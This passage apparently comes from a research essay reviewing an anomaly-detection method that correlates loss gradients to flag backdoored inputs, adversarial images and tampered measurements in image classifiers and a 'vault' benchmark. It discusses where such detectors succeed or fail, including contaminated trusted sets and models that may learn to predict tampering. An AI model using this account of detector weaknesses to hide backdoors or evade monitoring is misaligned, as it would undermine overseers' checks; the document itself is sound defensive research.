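The map could also fail to show a small shared component. If the earlier example had a second flat direction, two anomalies could have the gradients (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1). Each would have a correlation of 0.10 with the trusted input (10, 0, 0), but their correlation with each other would be only 0.01. If both also had a component of 0.3 along a third flat direction, that direction would be a true common signature, but the correlation between the anomalies would rise only to 0.09. The separate groups are therefore compatible with the partly shared features that Mahmoud and colleagues found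 across backdoors.

In another test, Keenan and colleagues contaminated the trusted set. When 5% of it carried the same trigger as the anomalies, the AUROC for average correlation fell from 0.984 to 0.931. When 5% carried a different trigger, a slight warping of the image, the AUROC was 0.983. They conclude that the second trigger uses a different mechanism, which would count against a common signature. But the classifier contained only the first backdoor, so the warping had no backdoor to activate, and the network may have treated the warped images as ordinary photographs.

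The house numbers come closest to a test of novelty, but they don't test harmless novelty, because a CIFAR-10 classifier has no right answer for them. On a standard benchmark of unfamiliar images, the method's AUROCs for CIFAR-10 were 0.85 to 0.87 when the images resembled the familiar ones and 0.90 to 0.94 when they were very different, though this required a different loss, based on all the model's output probabilities. The method evidently responds to unfamiliarity to some degree. Photographs of real airplanes from an odd angle would show whether it also flags images that the network classifies correctly in the usual way.

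### Adversarial inputs, which add no mechanism

Making an adversarial input doesn't involve changing the weights, so the attacker's need to preserve normal behaviour gives no reason to expect flat directions. The expected result depends on why the perturbation works. If it exploits fragile features that the network also uses on ordinary images, trusted inputs should depend on many of the same weights, and the correlation could stay high. If it exploits a quirk of one network's weights, that quirk could easily lie in flat directions.

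The ICML abstract calls the adversarial evidence preliminary. On a clean CIFAR-10 classifier, the batch version of the method had an AUROC of 0.982 for PGD and 0.972 for AutoAttack, which combines several attacks. Its AUROC was 0.888 for Square, which works without access to the gradient, and 0.880 for the one-step method behind the panda image. The PGD images on the map had perturbations of 8/255, a size at which Crawford and colleagues found almost no attacks that relied on quirks, but they still separated from clean images with the same label. Perhaps the loss traces reflect the combination of one animal's visible shape with another's fragile features. Measuring how adversarial gradients spread over sharp and flat directions, as in the small network, would test this directly.

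Earlier work on weight changes offers an explanation that requires no hidden mechanism. In *Adversarial Sample Detection for Deep Neural Network through Model Mutation Testing*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2018) made 500 slightly altered copies of a network and counted how often the copies' answers differed from the original's. At the smallest alteration they tried on CIFAR-10, the label changed 2.2% of the time for normal images, 14.1% for one-step adversarial images and 18.0% for ordinary images that the network had misclassified. Like Jin and colleagues, they suggest that most adversarial images lie only just across the boundary of the wrong class.

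Closeness to the boundary doesn't easily explain why PGD images were easier to detect than one-step images, since PGD usually pushes an image further into the wrong class. But one-step attacks also fail more often, and Keenan and colleagues don't report how many attacks succeeded. Including ordinary mistakes among the normal cases would help settle this.

Cohen, Sapiro and Giryes (2019), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Influence Functions and Nearest Neighbors*, found a more distinctive sign of adversarial images. They used classical influence functions to find the training images that most supported the network's answer. For a normal image, these were usually also its nearest neighbours in the activations. For an adversarial image, the match was much weaker. A detector trained on this mismatch worked against six types of attack on three datasets. Backdoors probably wouldn't show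 the same mismatch, because the poisoned training images carrying the trigger should both support the answer and lie nearby. If so, the mismatch would distinguish adversarial inputs from backdoors.

### Tampering that the model learned to predict

Keenan and colleagues did not test tampered measurements, although Roger and colleagues had urged researchers to try new unsupervised techniques on them where possible. The flat-direction argument doesn't easily apply to tampered measurements, because it depends on someone having hidden a mechanism behind normal behaviour. In the vault benchmark, the model instead learns openly from thousands of tampered programs. Weights that track overwritten functions help it predict those programs, so they may well lie in sharp directions for the training data as a whole.

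If a defender measures curvature only on trusted programs, the same weights could instead look flat because none of those programs contains tampering, and the detector could flag a tampered program. It could flag an honest program with an unfamiliar loop for the same reason. Adding untrusted programs to the data used to choose the weight changes would make both the honest and the tampered ones look more normal.

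The method could still work if the model predicts "Diamond" on honest programs by keeping track of the diamond. Nudges to the weights that disturb this tracking would then raise the loss on both trusted programs and unfamiliar honest ones, but would have less effect on programs that overwrite the text description. If the model instead predicts each check by following the code line by line, the loss traces of real and fake positives might correlate equally well with those of the trusted programs. Comparing these correlations in the existing vault data would show which is the case.
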